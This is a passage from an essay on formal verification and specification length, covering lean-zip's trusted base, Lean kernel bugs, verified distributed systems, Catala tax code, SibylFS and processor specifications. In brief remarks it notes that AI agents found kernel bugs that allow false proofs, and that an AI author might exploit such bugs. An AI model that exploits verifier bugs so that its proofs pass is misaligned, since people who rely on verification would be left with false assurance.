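De Moura's final step suggests that the readable decompressor could also serve as the format's specification, in the form of an executable reference model. People would then have to compare that program with the standard, but not the optimised one.

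### A procedure for counting

To find out what a theorem about a program depends on, we can start from its statement and work outwards:

1. Read the statement, and check that it is about the functions the program actually calls.
2. Look up every definition the statement uses, then the definitions those use, and so on. Stop at the implementation, because the theorem holds for it however it works.
3. List the axioms, which are statements the proof assistant accepts without proof.
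4. Add the proof checker.
5. Add the compiler, and any extraction tool that translates the verified program into another language first.
6. Add the runtime, the code that manages memory and files while the program runs.
7. Add the unverified code that calls the verified functions or prepares their input.
8. Write down what the theorem assumes about files, networks, memory and hardware.

For lean-zip, the list looks like this:

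| Item | What it contains | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Round-trip theorem, 3 lines of Lean | Nobody |
| Supporting definitions | Bytes, byte arrays, whole numbers, errors | All Lean users |
| Axioms | Normally at most three standard ones | Most Lean users |
| Proof checker | Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines | All Lean users |
| Compilers | Lean's compiler, then a C compiler | Everyone who runs compiled Lean programs |
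| Runtime | C++ code and libraries | Everyone who runs Lean programs |
| Unverified code | ZIP and tar archives, links to C libraries | Only lean-zip's users |
| Environment | File system, available memory, processor | Everyone, in different forms |

The supporting definitions are short because the statement doesn't refer to the format. If it did, that row would include the few hundred lines of `valid`.

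A reader can catch a mistake at the first step. The theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`, but the example in kim-em's *lean-zip* README calls `Zlib.compress`. The README describes the library as Lean bindings for zlib and Zstandard, so `Zlib.compress` appears to pass the data to the C library. If so, anyone who copied the example would be running code the theorem doesn't cover.

CC mentions an estimate, from a paper on Lean Atlas, that people can skip 95–99% of proofs. That would make reviewing 20 to 100 times as efficient, though CC calls the conversion naive. The multiple also compares reviewing with reading the proofs, and it leaves out the last four rows of the table.

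### What the fuzzers found

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to C libraries, then had Claude look for faults. He didn't want Claude to learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 executions, and also wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

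It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra bytes for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by listing the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. In Lean's logic, a byte array can have any length, so the problem doesn't exist there.

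The other fault was in lean-zip's archive code, which reads the file sizes listed in a ZIP file and requests that much memory without checking them. A tiny ZIP file that lists a size of several exabytes crashes the program, whereas `unzip` first checks the listed size against the actual file. Nobody had proved anything about this code, and Gopinathan calls this a missing specification. The missing requirement is only about a line long, but stating it formally would also require defining how files behave.

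Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem. But the 105 million executions are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and most of their inputs were probably damaged files that the theorem doesn't cover. The clean result is better evidence of Lean's memory safety as a programming language, since an array index in Lean normally has to be proved within bounds or checked at run time, much as in Rust.

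The README lists two further problems, and better proofs about DEFLATE wouldn't fix either one. While lean-zip is extracting an archive, another user of the same computer could replace a folder with a link and redirect the files. The functions that decompress data piece by piece have no limit on their output.

### Axioms and proof checkers

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard. One lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The other two concern when two statements, or two elements of certain constructed types, count as equal.

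The list can expose a bad proof. When Trail of Bits constructed an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the command printed a fourth axiom, which came from `native_decide`. This feature runs compiled code and accepts the result as true, so the theorem also depends on the compiler. Lean's definition of a string function gave an empty string for a certain input, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. Together, these results imply that an empty string isn't empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

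A clean axiom list doesn't rule out a fault in the kernel. In July 2026, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if we start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1, we always reach 1. According to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026), the proof's axiom list was empty. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the proof. It took three days to trace the trick. According to Lean, nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a proof could exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time.

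Independent checkers are still useful, as Lean's other bugs from that summer show. An OpenAI agent used one bug in Lean's kernel to build two proofs of a contradiction, and Nanoda rejected both. Nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited another bug, though Lean's developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

Checkers can also share a component. Lean's runtime counts how many places refer to each object, and on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory this count could overflow. The runtime might then free memory that the kernel was still using, and someone could have built on this bug to prove a contradiction. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. lean4lean is written in Lean, so it probably isn't independent in this respect.

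Many people look for faults in the shared items. Lean's July 22 release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another kernel bug. A reviewer of lean-zip therefore doesn't need to start by reading the kernel. But the runtime's memory error affected every version of Lean to date, and wide use alone hadn't exposed it before somebody found it by testing one compression library.

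Rocq has a similar record. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) reports that Rocq has accepted proofs of contradictions at least that often. One bug involved data types with more than 255 kinds of value. Monniaux and Boulmé worry little about such bugs in CompCert, because its developers wouldn't exploit one on purpose, and a mistake would also have to get past code review and testing. That is reasonable when the authors are humans who want a correct compiler, but less so when the author is an AI that looks for such bugs.

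### Extraction

Most Rocq programs run outside Rocq. An unverified tool extracts them into a language such as OCaml, dropping the proofs, and an ordinary compiler then compiles the extracted code.

Mistakes are easiest to make where the extracted program meets handwritten code. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a Rocq program that assumes a constant is less than 10, while an instruction to the extraction tool sets it to 11. Rocq accepts this, and the program runs with a value that the proofs exclude. Functions can cause the same problem. In Rocq, calling a function twice with the same argument gives the same result, so `f(x) = f(x)` can be proved. If `f` stands for an OCaml function that returns how many times it has been called, the comparison is false when the program runs.

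Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code, but they note that few large projects use the extraction tool, so it has been tested less than one might hope.

Several projects have tried to reduce this part of the trusted base:

- **MetaCoq** includes a verified type checker for Rocq's logic and a verified procedure for removing proofs from programs.
- **CertiCoq** translates Rocq programs into Clight, CompCert's simplified C. Together with MetaCoq, it is meant to give Rocq's own kernel a verified path to assembly.
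- **Œuf** translates Rocq programs into another of CompCert's intermediate languages.
- **CakeML** is a verified compiler that can run inside the proof assistant HOL4, so its users don't need an unverified extraction tool.

With all of these, people still have to trust a definition of the final language, and CompCert's incomplete lists of registers show that such definitions can be wrong.

In *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, Carlsson and Rönning (2022) used CakeML to produce an executable compressor. They ran out of time to implement DEFLATE fully, and their program follows it only "to a large extent". A verified compiler such as CakeML's preserves what a program does, including any departure from the standard.

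### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

lean-zip is a single library that one person fuzzed over a weekend. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at verified software more systematically. They spent more than eight months on three systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and documentation, and simulated lost packets, duplicate packets and disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They reported what they found to the developers, who confirmed the problems but disputed whether one of them was a bug.

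| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Verdi relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and crashed when it got half of one. Chapar relied on the network never duplicating or losing packets, but used a protocol that allows both. Verdi also deleted its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data.

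One of the 11 was in a verified function, which called itself once for each log entry that a slow server had missed. After more than 500,000 requests, it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Its result would have been correct, but the theorem didn't cover memory use.

The disputed bug was in IronFleet's specification. If a reply gets lost, a client may resend "add 1 to the counter", and the server should recognise the duplicate. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves. They also added a comment to the code. Both positions are reasonable, but someone who read only the specification could easily have missed the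 omission.

The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. A check inside an `if` statement repeated the statement's condition, so the check could never fail.

The worst tool bug was also in IronFleet. Its build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the message that there were no errors, so it missed the next message, that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the build program therefore reported success for any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. IronFleet's download contained incompatible libraries that caused this crash. Years later, libcrux's build had a similar weakness and accepted some proofs without checking them.

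Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in components that typically have only a few hundred lines, while the three systems have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof. This is encouraging because reviewers know where to begin. But the study excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it doesn't show that the rest of the trusted base is reliable. It also covered only three systems, all of them research prototypes.

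The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is more impressive because they looked for them specifically. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because three of these systems are much larger than the verified ones and all four have many more users.

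The researchers turned their methods into a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One test checks for gaps in a specification by disabling random pieces of the implementation and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. The test rediscovered IronFleet's gap, taking an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. The same idea works on the round-trip theorem, which remains true if we delete the compression.

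## Tax law in Catala: specification languages for readers who do not program

A tax lawyer can tell whether a household's tax has been calculated correctly, but few can read code or formal logic. Cryptographers who don't know F* can read Cryptol or hacspec instead, but they still need to know how to program.

Catala is a programming language for statutes and regulations that computer scientists and lawyers designed together. Its compiler translates Catala code into ordinary languages such as JavaScript, so the formal specification is also the program. This removes the need to prove that a separate implementation satisfies the specification, but someone must still judge whether the specification matches the law. When the language was still a plan, one of its designers, Nicolas Chataing, wrote that this approach moves the work of verification to the formal annotations of the law, which lawyers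 must be able to read and check.

### One provision and its exceptions

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, take Section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. People who sell their home pay no tax on the profit, up to a limit, if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. In a Catala file, each paragraph of the statute comes directly before its formal version. Here are two paragraphs, with the statute shortened and the code slightly simplified:

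```
(b)(1)     The exclusion shall not exceed $250,000.

           definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  For some joint returns, replace $250,000 with $500,000.

           exception definition gain_cap
             under condition paragraph_A_applies
             consequence equals $500,000
```

Another rule makes `paragraph_A_applies` true for a married couple who file jointly if at least one of them owned the home for long enough, both lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years. Suppose three sellers each make a profit of $400,000, and all meet the ownership and residence requirements:

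| Seller | Limit | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single person | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple who meet all the conditions | $500,000 | $0 |
| Single person who used the exclusion last year | No exclusion | $400,000 |

The last row follows from paragraph (b)(3), which cancels the whole exclusion for people who used it recently. A reader who stopped at (b)(1) would get the second and third rows wrong.

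Statutes often begin with a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Default logic is a formal way to reason with such rules, and Catala builds on it:

1. If no exception applies, the general rule does.
2. If one exception applies, it replaces the general rule.
3. If several apply and none has priority, the program stops with an error, even if they all give the same result.

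Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate this with an invented income tax:

```
the rate is 20%
    exception: 10% if income is at most $10,000
    exception: 15% if there are three or more children
```

A household with three children and an income of $50,000 pays 15%, or $7,500. If its income is $10,000, both exceptions apply, and it could owe either $1,000 or $1,500. A programmer who wrote these rules as a chain of "if" and "else" would give priority to whichever exception they tested first, perhaps without noticing. The Catala program stops, and a lawyer can then decide which exception should take priority.

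Catala programs do not report every omission. If no rule gives an amount a value, the program stops when it needs that amount. But a yes-or-no condition is false unless some rule makes it true. If the programmers forgot a rule that made certain families eligible for a benefit, the program would deny those families the benefit without reporting an error.

### Lawyers and programmers together

Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a French government agency. In such agencies, lawyers write a detailed description of the rules in ordinary language, which programmers then implement, often without looking at the statute. The researchers found that the descriptions were often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers then checked the program with test cases.

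*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) explains why such tests leave gaps. The French income tax program has thousands of input variables, and a lawyer has to work out the right answer to each test by hand. Lawyers also have to guess where the program might be wrong, because they can't read it.

With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together. They needed four two-hour sessions to formalise about 15% of Section 121. One question was how many days make two years (730, because a regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose). Another was whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence must be the same two years (they need not be).

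*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that translating the French housing benefit rules took 50 hours of such sessions, plus 120 hours of legal research and other programming. The work exposed mistakes in a government order, which gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected the order in July 2022.

An earlier translation of French family benefits exposed a mistake in OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the official benefits simulator. Families with one child in France's overseas territories are exempt from an income limit, but OpenFisca had left out this exemption. Merigoux and colleagues found the omission by reading OpenFisca's code. Comparing results with the official simulator had not revealed any differences.

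Goutagny and colleagues automated part of the testing. Their tool runs a Catala program on one household and records which conditions determined the result. It then calculates how the household would have to differ for the program to take another path, and runs that case next. For housing benefits, it generated 186,390 tests in less than seven hours of processor time. The tool detects a division by zero or a conflict between exceptions automatically, but a lawyer has to judge whether an amount is right. At one minute per test, checking them all would take well over a year of full-time work.

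There is little evidence on how well lawyers can check Catala by reading it. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students who had never programmed the beginning of Section 121, with a bug planted by replacing "≤" with "≥". After ten minutes of reading and fifteen minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of them had spotted the bug. The researchers find this very encouraging for a two-hour crash course. Still, five students were willing to certify a wrong program, although they were French and the law was American. More generally, Chechik and colleagues write that researchers understand little about how to check whether a specification reflects what its users want.

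Catala still seems to be at the trial stage. In *Experience report* (2023), Merigoux aimed to replicate CRISTAL, the system that calculates housing benefits for the French family benefits agency. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports completed proofs of concept with that agency and the French tax authority, but doesn't mention any use in real decisions.

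### Longer than the statute

The law on housing benefits filled 106 pages in 2022. With the Catala code added, the document had 285 pages, so the code took up about 1.7 times as much space as the law. The code alone was 7,000 lines. By 2024, the file had 19,655 lines, including the law.

The family benefits file has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. OpenFisca's version had 365 lines of Python for the same benefits, but it missed a rule. The family benefits agency's software has 6.9 million lines of COBOL, but it covers many benefits and presumably does much more than calculate amounts.

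Catala makes it much easier to find the code for a given rule, but it doesn't give lawyers less to read than the law or an ordinary program. The French tax authority has published its income tax program, which it wrote in its own language, M. *Catala* (2022), a paper in the bulletin of the French computing society, prints an expression from this program and says it is impossible to tell which article of the law it represents without knowing what the programmer was thinking. In a Catala file, a lawyer can compare an article with the code directly below it. When parliament amends the article, programmers also know where to start changing the code.

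Lawyers who rely on this comparison still have to trust the compiler, which had about 13,000 lines in 2021. Merigoux and colleagues proved that their method of translating exceptions into ordinary code is correct, but the compiler doesn't use the verified version. Its developers compared the relevant 100 lines of the two versions by eye.

### Z with English commentary

An older approach is to write the specification in mathematical notation and explain it alongside in ordinary language. The developers of SHOLIS did this in the 1990s with Z, a notation based on set theory. SHOLIS advises crews of British naval ships on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land, and sounds an alarm if conditions such as wind exceed the limits.

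*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes a specification of about 300 pages, written in Z and English with some extra mathematics. The program has 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 are Ada declarations and statements and the rest are annotations, comments and blank lines. At the number of lines per page used above for seL4, the 27,000 lines would fill about 470 pages, so the specification is a little over 60% as long as the code.

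Two teams formally reviewed the specification. Engineers then tried to prove properties of it, for example that every operation has a permitted result whenever the program may use it. They found 50 faults that the reviews had missed. During the same period, another team put similar effort into writing about 300 pages of tests from the specification and found four faults. King and colleagues believe that the proofs were more effective because they forced people to understand the Z text more deeply.

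At least seven of the faults were missing cases, and eleven were contradictions. In four others, the specification failed to determine the value of some variable. This is easy to do in Z. Suppose an operation should switch on the alarm, and somebody specifies it like this, where the prime marks a value after the operation:

```
alarm′ = on
```

This also allows the operation to change the selected helicopter, because Z doesn't assume that everything else stays the same. The writer has to add:

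```
helicopter′ = helicopter
```

The English commentary might be "This operation switches on the alarm" in both cases, and most readers would be satisfied. Commentary helps people judge an operation's purpose, but they can easily read the formula as if it meant what the commentary describes.

### Tables

The Software Cost Reduction method, which the US Naval Research Laboratory promotes, uses tables instead of long formulas. Kwan (2005), in *On the Maintenance Costs of Formal Software Requirements Specifications*, explains that each variable has its own table, which contains every assignment to that variable. For the invented income tax, somebody might write:

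| Condition | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| Income is at most $10,000 | 10% |
| Three or more children | 15% |
| Income is above $10,000, and fewer than three children | 20% |

A reader can check whether every household fits at least one row and whether any household fits two. Here every household fits a row, but one with three children and an income of $10,000 fits both of the first two. We can give the low-income rate priority by changing the second condition to "Income is above $10,000, and three or more children". If we then changed "at most" to "below" in the first row, households with an income of exactly $10,000 would fit no row. Software can often check for both kinds of mistake, and the checks require no knowledge of taxes.

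The table has no general rule, so every row must exclude all the others. Adding a 12% rate for farmers would mean changing the existing conditions too. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, although one row can cover many of them. Catala can express a general rule and ten exceptions in eleven definitions, but readers then have to work out which exceptions overlap.

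Kwan's thesis grew out of a bet between his two supervisors about whether such tables make specifications easier to change. In a pilot experiment, one person specified two small systems, each once with tables and once with diagrams in a version of UML, a common design notation, and then updated all four specifications. Kwan found no evidence that the tables were easier to modify, but one participant is too few to settle the question. King and colleagues thought such tables less suitable than Z for SHOLIS, which has to keep a history of its sensor readings.

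### Controlled natural language

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a language such as English, with a grammar that gives each sentence a single formal meaning. Readers don't need to learn any symbols, so people who know the subject can quickly check whether a rule mentions the right people and things.

It is harder for them to check how the parts of a sentence fit together. Consider this rule:

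```
The clerk rejects a claim with a form.
```

In ordinary English, "The clerk rejects a claim with a form" can mean that the claim contains a form or that the clerk uses a form to reject it. Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs helped to develop after his defence of executable specifications, always uses the second meaning. To express the first, the author has to write something like "a claim that contains a form". A reader who doesn't know this convention could approve the sentence with the wrong meaning in mind, because ordinary words, unlike an unfamiliar symbol, wouldn't prompt the reader to look anything up.

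### What helps a reader

Catala's vocabulary is closer to English than Z's, but the language has a rigid structure. Lawyers helped choose its keywords and preferred full words to the compact notation that programmers like. They also distinguish conditions from amounts, so Catala uses `rule` for conditions and `definition` for amounts, although the compiler treats both the same way.

Running examples also helps lawyers, who are used to applying rules to particular cases. Catala's interpreter can record which definition it used at each step and where the corresponding passage is in the statute. A lawyer who gets an unexpected amount can use this record to find the article responsible. The generated tests help for the same reason, if somebody picks out a manageable number of them.

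It is harder to write rules that readers can understand in isolation. The line that sets the limit to $250,000 looks complete but doesn't mention the exception for couples. Catala has this problem because statutes have it. The tables avoid it by collecting everything about a variable in one place. Catala's compiler also has to collect all the definitions of a variable, so a tool could show them to the reader together.

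Placing code beside the law makes mistakes easier to find, but people can still overlook them. One of Merigoux's slides quotes the requirement in Section 121 that the periods add up to "2 years or more". The pseudocode above it tests for `> 2 years`, which would wrongly deny the exclusion to someone who lived in the home for exactly two years. The Catala version on a later slide correctly uses `>=`.

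A more serious objection is that readable code can make one interpretation of the law look like the law itself. COHUBICOL, a project that studies legal technology, quotes Catala's website as saying that the language aims for "semantic equivalence with the law itself". Merigoux's own analysis of legal ambiguity suggests this is often impossible. Clearer drafting can fix an ambiguous sentence or two articles that conflict, but lawmakers also leave some terms vague on purpose. People can argue in court for the interpretation that favours them, whereas a program has to apply one that somebody chose in advance, unless it lets the user choose. If the Catala code beside an article contains only that interpretation, a reader may not realise there was a choice.

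## Software with long required behaviour: an agent manager, file systems and processors

Much everyday software is more like tax law than like sorting or cryptography, because its users depend on hundreds of separate rules, few of which follow from the others. A specification that includes all these rules will be long, and some people argue that it will amount to a second copy of the code.

### Symphony's specification in English

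Symphony, from OpenAI, manages AI agents that write software. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026), Symphony watches a project's task list, gives each active task its own agent and restarts agents that crash or stall. People review the finished work. OpenAI published Symphony mainly as SPEC.md, a specification in English, and suggests that users ask an AI agent to build it in any programming language. OpenAI also released a version written in Elixir, but its documentation, quoted by Lossless Group, describes that version as a prototype for evaluation only.

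The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez used Symphony as a counterexample in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to generate a working program reliably has to become code, or something very much like it. SPEC.md lists the fields of data records with their types, gives formulas, and includes pseudocode for starting the service. This formula determines how many milliseconds Symphony waits before it retries a failed task:

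```
delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)
```

With the default maximum of five minutes, it waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds after the next four, and five minutes after each later failure. A formal specification would need much the same line, because these numbers don't follow from any simpler requirement.

Gonzalez puts SPEC.md at one sixth the size of the Elixir code, but doesn't explain what the count includes. Some of SPEC.md's length is avoidable, since one section deliberately repeats the configuration settings to help AI agents. Even with that repetition, someone who could rely on SPEC.md instead of the code would have far less to read.

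Claude Code built a version of Symphony in Haskell from SPEC.md, but Gonzalez had to prompt it to fix several bugs. Even after the error messages stopped, Symphony's agent made no progress on a task that only required creating an empty Git repository.

This shows that pages of formulas and field names don't guarantee a working program. The program may have failed because SPEC.md left out something that every working version needs, or because Claude broke a rule in SPEC.md. With a formal specification, a broken rule would have made the proof fail, but an omission could still have gone unnoticed. To require that tasks make progress, the specification would also have to describe how the coding agent responds to Symphony's messages.

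Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a data format with a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests. Most YAML programs still don't conform fully. That is a good argument for proof, because if the specification were formal, attempts to prove these programs correct would fail. Gonzalez also quotes Edsger Dijkstra, who credited formal symbols with freeing mathematics from "verbal precision". Dijkstra's argument also favours formal specifications over English ones.

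English can work better than it did for Symphony. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, had AI models generate a file system from structured English. For each function, they specified what must be true before and after it runs, which other functions it may use, and which locks it must hold so that simultaneous operations don't interfere. Two of the four models got all 45 modules right, judging by tests and manual inspection. The generated file system, about 4,300 lines of C, failed 64 of 754 standard tests, in every case because it lacked a feature. The specification was shorter than the C code in every part they compared.

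However, they took the design from AtomFS, a formally verified file system, and reused some of its formal conditions. For `rename`, the hardest function, they also prescribed the algorithm and the locking scheme, so the specification described how the code should work as well as what it should do. One model got none of the five modules that handle simultaneous operations right without the locking rules, but got four right with them. It got the fifth right after another AI agent had reviewed the code and asked for corrections.

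### SibylFS: what file systems may do

In a simplified example from Liu and colleagues, the function that creates a file returns 0 on success and −1 on failure. Programs usually need to know why an operation failed, and POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, defines dozens of error codes. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) formally specifies which results POSIX file operations may return. The specification is written in Lem, a language that a tool translates into definitions for Isabelle and into a program that checks recorded behaviour.

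| Part of SibylFS | Lines, without comments |
|---|---|
| Operations on files and directories | 1,388 |
| Processes, open files and the interface to programs | 818 |
| Contents of files and directories | 502 |
| Finding the file that a path refers to | 291 |
| Types, permissions and other supporting text | 1,879 |
| Formal properties of the specification | 1,103 |
| Total | 5,981 |

The formal properties presumably add no requirements, so a reader would have about 4,900 lines to check.

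Error cases take up much of this. If a program renames a file to the name of a directory that isn't empty, POSIX allows three different error codes, and the file system returns whichever belongs to the check it does first. SibylFS combines five groups of checks for `rename`, shown here without their arguments:

```
    rename_checks               (* for example, the file doesn't exist *)
||| rename_checks_root          (* it is the root directory *)
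||| rename_checks_subdir        (* a directory would move into itself *)
||| rename_checks_parentdirs    (* a parent directory is missing *)
||| rename_checks_perms         (* the user lacks permission *)
```

The symbol `|||` means that the file system may return an error from any of these groups. The text is short, but each line stands for a definition with several cases.

Paths add more rules. The path `/tmp/f.txt/` ends in a slash, which should mean that `f.txt` is a directory, but Linux sometimes accepts it for an ordinary file. If a path ends in a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another, the operation may act on the link or on its target. This depends on the operation, its options and whether the path ends in a slash.

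Platforms also behave differently. If a program tries to delete a directory with the operation for deleting files, Linux returns the error EISDIR, while Apple's OS X returns EPERM as POSIX requires. SibylFS has separate variants for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. When Ridge and colleagues first compared OS X with the POSIX variant, about 5,000 tests failed for `open` alone. The team needed four to six weeks to work out the rules behind the failures.

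Some rules exist only for compatibility. If a program on Linux opens a file for appending and then asks to write at a particular position, Linux ignores the position and writes at the end, contrary to POSIX. Existing programs may depend on this behaviour, so the Linux variant of the specification has to include it.

Ridge and colleagues acknowledge that a good specification for listing a directory is more complex than any particular implementation. Suppose a directory contains a, b and c. A program starts listing it, and the first call returns a. Another program then deletes b and adds d. The remaining calls must return c exactly once, may return b or d, and must not return a again. If a program now creates b again, it still may or may not appear. SibylFS therefore keeps one set of names that must still appear and another of names that may, and updates both whenever the directory changes,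 whereas a file system just returns some list of names.

How much reading SibylFS saves depends on the file system. *Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives 50,000 lines of code for Linux's ext4 and 130,000 for Btrfs, so SibylFS is 12% as long as the first and 5% as long as the second. But it is longer than Liu and colleagues' file system, which has 4,300 lines of C. These comparisons are inexact because SibylFS doesn't cover crashes, disk errors or full disks, which matter a great deal in ext4, and Liu and colleagues' file system keeps everything in memory and follows only one platform's conventions. They still suggest that SibylFS is shorter than ext4 and Btrfs mostly because it leaves out how a file system stores data quickly and safely.

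The length of the SibylFS specification allowed it to be accurate. For ext4 and two related file systems on Linux, it accepted the results of all but 9 of 21,070 tests, and the test setup caused most of those 9 rejections.

### Processor instructions

An instruction-set architecture defines what each of a processor's instructions does, and the processor implements that definition. Proofs about machine code, such as seL4's, depend on a formal version of the definition.

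The manual for 64-bit Arm processors had 6,300 pages in 2017. Arm writes the descriptions of instructions in its own language, ASL. Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019), in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, translated them automatically into Sail, a language for defining instruction sets, and wrote definitions of simpler architectures by hand:

| Architecture | Lines of specification |
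|---|---|
| MIPS | 2,000 |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 5,000 |
| Armv8.3-A, public version | 23,000 |
| Armv8.3-A, Arm's internal version | 30,000 |
| Armv8.5-A | 125,000 |

The last figure comes from Peter Sewell's slides, *Fixing the Foundations with Semantics and Capabilities* (2019). That many lines would fill about 2,200 pages at the number of lines per page used above for seL4. The increase from 30,000 lines is partly due to broader coverage. According to its documentation, *Sail Arm-v8.5-A* includes all 32-bit and 64-bit instructions, whereas the earlier versions left out the 32-bit ones and the internal version also left out vector instructions.

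Addition shows why Arm's definition is so much longer than RISC-V's. This is the instruction that adds a constant to register n and stores the result in register d, in simplified notation based on Sail's documentation and on Armstrong and colleagues' paper:

```
RISC-V:   X[d] = X[n] + constant

Arm:      a = (SP if n == 31 else X[n])
          result, new_flags = add_with_carry(a, constant, 0)
          if set_flags:
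              flags = new_flags
          if d == 31 and not set_flags:
              SP = result
          else:
              X[d] = result
```

SP is the stack pointer, which holds the address of the data that the current function is using. Register number 31 means SP when it is the source, but when it is the destination it means SP only if the instruction doesn't also set the condition flags, which record things like whether the result was zero. These rules don't follow from the definition of addition, so the specification has to include them.

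Even these lines leave out most of the detail. `X` is a function that selects the right register and performs various checks. While Linux was starting up, each Arm instruction called about 800 auxiliary functions on average. *Sail small arm*, by Flur, Gray and colleagues, gives a much smaller definition, meant to be short enough for one person to read and understand, but it supports only short test programs and small compiled functions.

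The Sail definitions fit the title of Gonzalez's post better than SPEC.md does. A tool translates them into emulators, several of which can boot a complete operating system, so the specification is itself a program. It is still useful as a specification because a processor uses elaborate hardware to run the same instructions much faster.

Notation also affects the counts. *The Vienna Architecture Description Language* (2024) defines the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions in 150 lines. Much of the difference from the 5,000 lines of Sail comes from leaving out features such as multiplication. But the language also has macros, which let an author write a repeated pattern once. One of its specifications expands from 303 lines to 165,988. Macros don't shorten a rule that appears only once, like the one about register 31.

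### A lower bound on length

A short argument shows that no notation can get around this. Let S(x, y) be a formula stating that y is an acceptable output for the input x. Choose a theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that proves only true statements. Suppose that for every x, the theory can prove S(x, y) for at least one y. Then this program satisfies the specification:

```
def run(x):
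    for text in every_text():               # all finite texts, shortest first
        y = output_proved_by(text, S, x)    # y if the text is a valid proof
        if y is not None:                   #   of S(x, y), otherwise None
            return y
```

The program always finds an answer, because some text is a proof. The answer is acceptable, because the theory proves only true statements. The program consists of the text of S, with its supporting definitions, and a search procedure that is the same for every specification. If c is the length of the search procedure, then:

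```
shortest program that satisfies S  ≤  length of S + c
length of S  ≥  shortest program that satisfies S − c
```

A specification can therefore be shorter than the shortest program that satisfies it by at most the constant c. The search procedure includes a proof checker, so c would be a few thousand lines if we used something like Lean's kernel. With c that large, the bound doesn't restrict the one-line specification of the square root, but it matters for software that needs tens of thousands of lines even in its simplest form.

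The condition about proofs always holds for verified programs of this kind. If a theory proves that a program stops and that its output satisfies S for every input, it can prove this for each particular input by working through the program's steps. The condition fails for some specifications that no program satisfies. One example is the one-line specification "Answer yes if program x eventually stops, and no otherwise", which Alan Turing proved no program can satisfy. For software that keeps running, such as a file system, x can be the current state and a request, and y the new state and the reply.

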